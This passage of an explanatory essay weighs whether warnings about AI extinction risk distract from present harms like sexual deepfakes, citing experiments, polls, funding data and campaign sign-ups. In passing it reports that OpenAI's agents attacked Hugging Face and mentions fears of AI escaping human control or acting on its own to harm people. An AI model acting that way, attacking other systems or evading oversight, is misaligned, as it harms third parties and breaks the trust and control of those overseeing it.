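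The EU's test could still serve as a model for other dangers. A regulator would ask whether a harmful result is foreseeable and reproducible, and whether the developer has taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This is easy to check for fake nudes, because an inspector can run the software on a photograph of a consenting volunteer and see the result. But an inspector can't make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps people build one, and the trial with novices in Boston showed that a model's correct answers are a poor guide to what someone can do in a laboratory. Regulators would have to judge the developer's precautions without seeing the harm, which is closer to what the EU's rules on systemic risk already require.

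Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the harm is huge, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $10 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million, or 1 per cent of the expected harm. A threat of damages that would deter the maker of a nudify app would barely affect this company's decision. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though no insurer would cover a trillion dollars. This is a good reason for rules that apply before release, like the limit on computing power that Leahy wanted for AGI.

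Regulating the start of the supply chain may nevertheless suit advanced AI better than deepfakes. Anyone can already download an image generator good enough for abuse and run it at home, so rules on new models come late. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies have and governments can count. If lawmakers wait to see whether supply-chain rules work on nudify apps before applying them to the largest developers, they will be testing those rules where they are least effective.

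## Does concern about one problem reduce concern about the other?

Leahy and ControlAI hoped that worry about deepfakes would lead to action on advanced AI. Critics of work on existential risk, however, say that talk of extinction takes money, attention and lawmaking away from people AI already harms, including victims of deepfakes. Some people who fear extinction complain that a focus on smaller harms distracts from the largest one.

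Research on public opinion offers little support for either complaint. Reading about extinction does not consistently make people care less about present harms, and many people worry about both. The critics have a stronger argument about budgets and lawmakers' time, but there is much less evidence on those.

### The charge against extinction talk

In the spring of 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and leading scientists and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics responded within weeks. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". It argued that these narratives encourage countries to race, attract investment to AI companies and let a small group of executives dominate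 the debate about regulation.

That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that giving hypothetical harms priority over existing ones diverts resources and legislative attention. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also thought that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, those risks included child sexual exploitation material and disinformation.

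Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made a similar complaint about speculative predictions. His complaint is some evidence against the idea that extinction talk serves technology companies, because if it did, Meta would have little reason to discourage it.

Victims of deepfakes have waited a long time for help. Storey's *More protection against 'deepfakes' urged as petition handed to Downing Street* reports that "Jodie", a London woman, discovered around 2021 that somebody had used her pictures to make sexual deepfakes. The police said they could not bring charges. In early 2026, on the day a new offence of deepfake abuse came into force, she took a petition with more than 70,000 signatures to the prime minister's office. The law had failed her about two years before extinction became a prominent political subject, so talk of extinction cannot have caused the original neglect.

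### Attention and money after 2023

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues broke down the critics' argument that talk of extinction from AI distracts from present harms. They listed four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

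Swoboda and colleagues found the critics' argument largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Governor Newsom signed deepfake laws but vetoed SB 1047, the reverse of what the argument predicts. They accept that some trade-offs are possible, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

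Swoboda and colleagues draw their evidence on attention and funding partly from an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023. The analyst, who works in AI governance and leans towards the extinction camp, compared public interest in present harms before and after the warnings of spring 2023. Google searches for AI ethics, and for most of the advocates and organisations in that field, held steady or rose. In a statistical model, interest in existential risk had little effect on most of these searches, though it was associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League.

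The model assumes that no unmeasured event affected interest in both subjects, which the analyst admits is unrealistic. A widely read news story about AI could have increased both kinds of search and made it look as though one had caused the other.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings about extinction, it gave the organisation $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, so these figures might not yet reflect a shift in their priorities.

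The policy evidence in the analysis is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses, and members of Congress introduced a bill on deepfakes that autumn. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international meetings and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

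The analysis has a bigger gap for readers interested in synthetic media, because neither the search terms nor the grants concerned deepfakes specifically. Laws passed since then provide some of the missing evidence. Lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the EU have all acted against sexual deepfakes, which suggests that concern about extinction has not taken up all their time.

The EU has delayed its duties on "high-risk" systems, which address the kind of present harm that critics say is neglected. But nothing suggests that fear of extinction caused the delay.

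### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. 1,500 were British and the rest were American.

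Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about either present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. They count deepfake pornography, misinformation and biased decisions among the immediate risks. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

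The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. "Not significant" means the change could easily be due to chance after allowing for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
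| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, but the only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms. That fall did not recur in the June experiment, which had more participants. Allowing for chance matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four of those hypotheses would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance.

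Whatever they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened.

The experiments measured how people felt just after reading a few headlines, which is very different from measuring the effects of years of lobbying or news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

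Ratings of concern also don't account for limited budgets. Suppose, hypothetically, that a foundation's staff rate deepfake abuse 8 out of 10 and extinction 4, and divide $10 million in proportion. Deepfake work gets about $6.7 million. If they then read about extinction and raise its rating to 6, deepfake work gets about $5.7 million, even though its rating is still 8. If the foundation also increases the total to $12 million because of the new concern, deepfake work gets about $6.9 million, slightly more than at the start. Whether discussing extinction reduces funding for victims therefore depends on whether it increases the total enough to offset the smaller share, which a survey of individuals can't measure.

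*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. Arvind Narayanan, who analysed the 2024 election deepfakes with Kapoor, has gone further, saying he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on present harms and those on catastrophic risks have helped each other influence policy, even though they have mostly been unwilling to work together.

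### The charge against a focus on present harms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, has complained that small present-day problems derailed the effort to prevent this. With deepfakes, the worry is that people who hear about AI's dangers mostly through faked videos will think AI risk means fake media. They would then want fakes to be labeled and removed faster, which does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping control.

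Supporters of this view say that halting the development of more powerful AI would also limit some present harms, whereas a perfect deepfake detector would not change the risk of extinction. But a halt would do little for Jodie, because the software that makes fake nudes already exists.

Public opinion does not support the strong form of this charge, that years of news about deepfakes have taught most people to see fakes as the only danger. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered American voters in early 2026. In it, 89 per cent said that people should be told clearly when AI has made online content, and 52 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

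Even more people might fear loss of control if they had heard less about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi tested only how extinction warnings affect concern about present harms. To test the reverse, researchers could give some people stories about deepfakes and others unrelated news, then ask both groups how much they worry about loss of control and which laws they want.

### Which warnings move people to act

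Even if the two concerns don't compete, campaigners have to decide which to mention first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue against starting with extinction. They say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced.

To test this, they showed 1,063 Americans three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while existential risk came last overall.

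This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would make somebody write to a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of each one matters a great deal. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to fail.

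The closest evidence comes from a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, though none of the trial's six themes was deepfakes. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that 3,467 adults read about different AI harms before researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The researchers also noticed that anger about children's safety surged in written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok digitally undressing people was at its peak. That suggests deepfakes of children can provoke strong feelings, but the trial did not measure the effect of reading about them.

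Extinction warnings may worry people without leading them to act. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines increased concern, and so did a talk about AI existential risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who go to such a talk are hardly typical, but these results make it doubtful that most people shut out warnings about death.

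News events can also make an abstract danger concrete. Weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week when a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These numbers are small for an international movement, but they show that an extinction warning can recruit people in the right circumstances. Both message tests took place before these events, so extinction messages might score higher now.

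Getting people to act on nearby harms does not guarantee laws against distant ones. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a narrow campaign that led to broad regulation, but that law puts no duties on AI developers simply for developing models. The post concedes that the overlap between laws won on everyday harms and rules for the most capable models is the least proven part of its argument. ControlAI's switch from campaigning on deepfakes to campaigning on extinction risk did not noticeably slow its recruitment of legislators, though persuading politicians in private meetings is different from mobilising the public.

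Some campaigners now work on both problems. In early 2026 PauseAI marched past the London offices of several AI companies with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. About 300 people attended at the peak. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer for its article *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that present harms and less likely but very serious ones "don't have to be played out against each other".

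### Do the same people worry about both?

In the Fox News poll, 52 per cent were very concerned about AI taking control, and 80 per cent were extremely or very concerned that it was eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media. The second question covers more than deepfakes but clearly includes them.

Fox News did not report how many people gave both answers. Since the totals of 80 and 52 per cent add up to 132, at least 32 per cent of voters must have had both worries, and at most 52 per cent could have. If the two worries were unrelated, about 42 per cent would have had both. A higher share would mean that people who worry about one are more likely to worry about the other, while a lower share would fit the idea that the two compete.

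A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll implies a higher minimum overlap. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 77 per cent of Americans feared that rival countries would use AI to cause political chaos, such as with videos of events that never happened. Sixty-seven per cent thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. At least 44 per cent must therefore have held both views, though "beyond our control" could mean anything from unemployment to a machine takeover.

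More recent polls are consistent with this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

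Hoes and Gilardi found that people's ratings of existential risks and of immediate risks formed two separate clusters, so people distinguish between the two concerns. But people who worry about one may also worry about the other.

All these polls let people worry about as many things as they like. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities already want more careful AI development but do not yet consider the issue extremely important. If the two problems compete, they probably compete for a place among people's top few priorities. A survey could test this by asking people to divide a fixed sum between helping victims of deepfakes and preventing loss of control over AI, before and after they read about one of the two.
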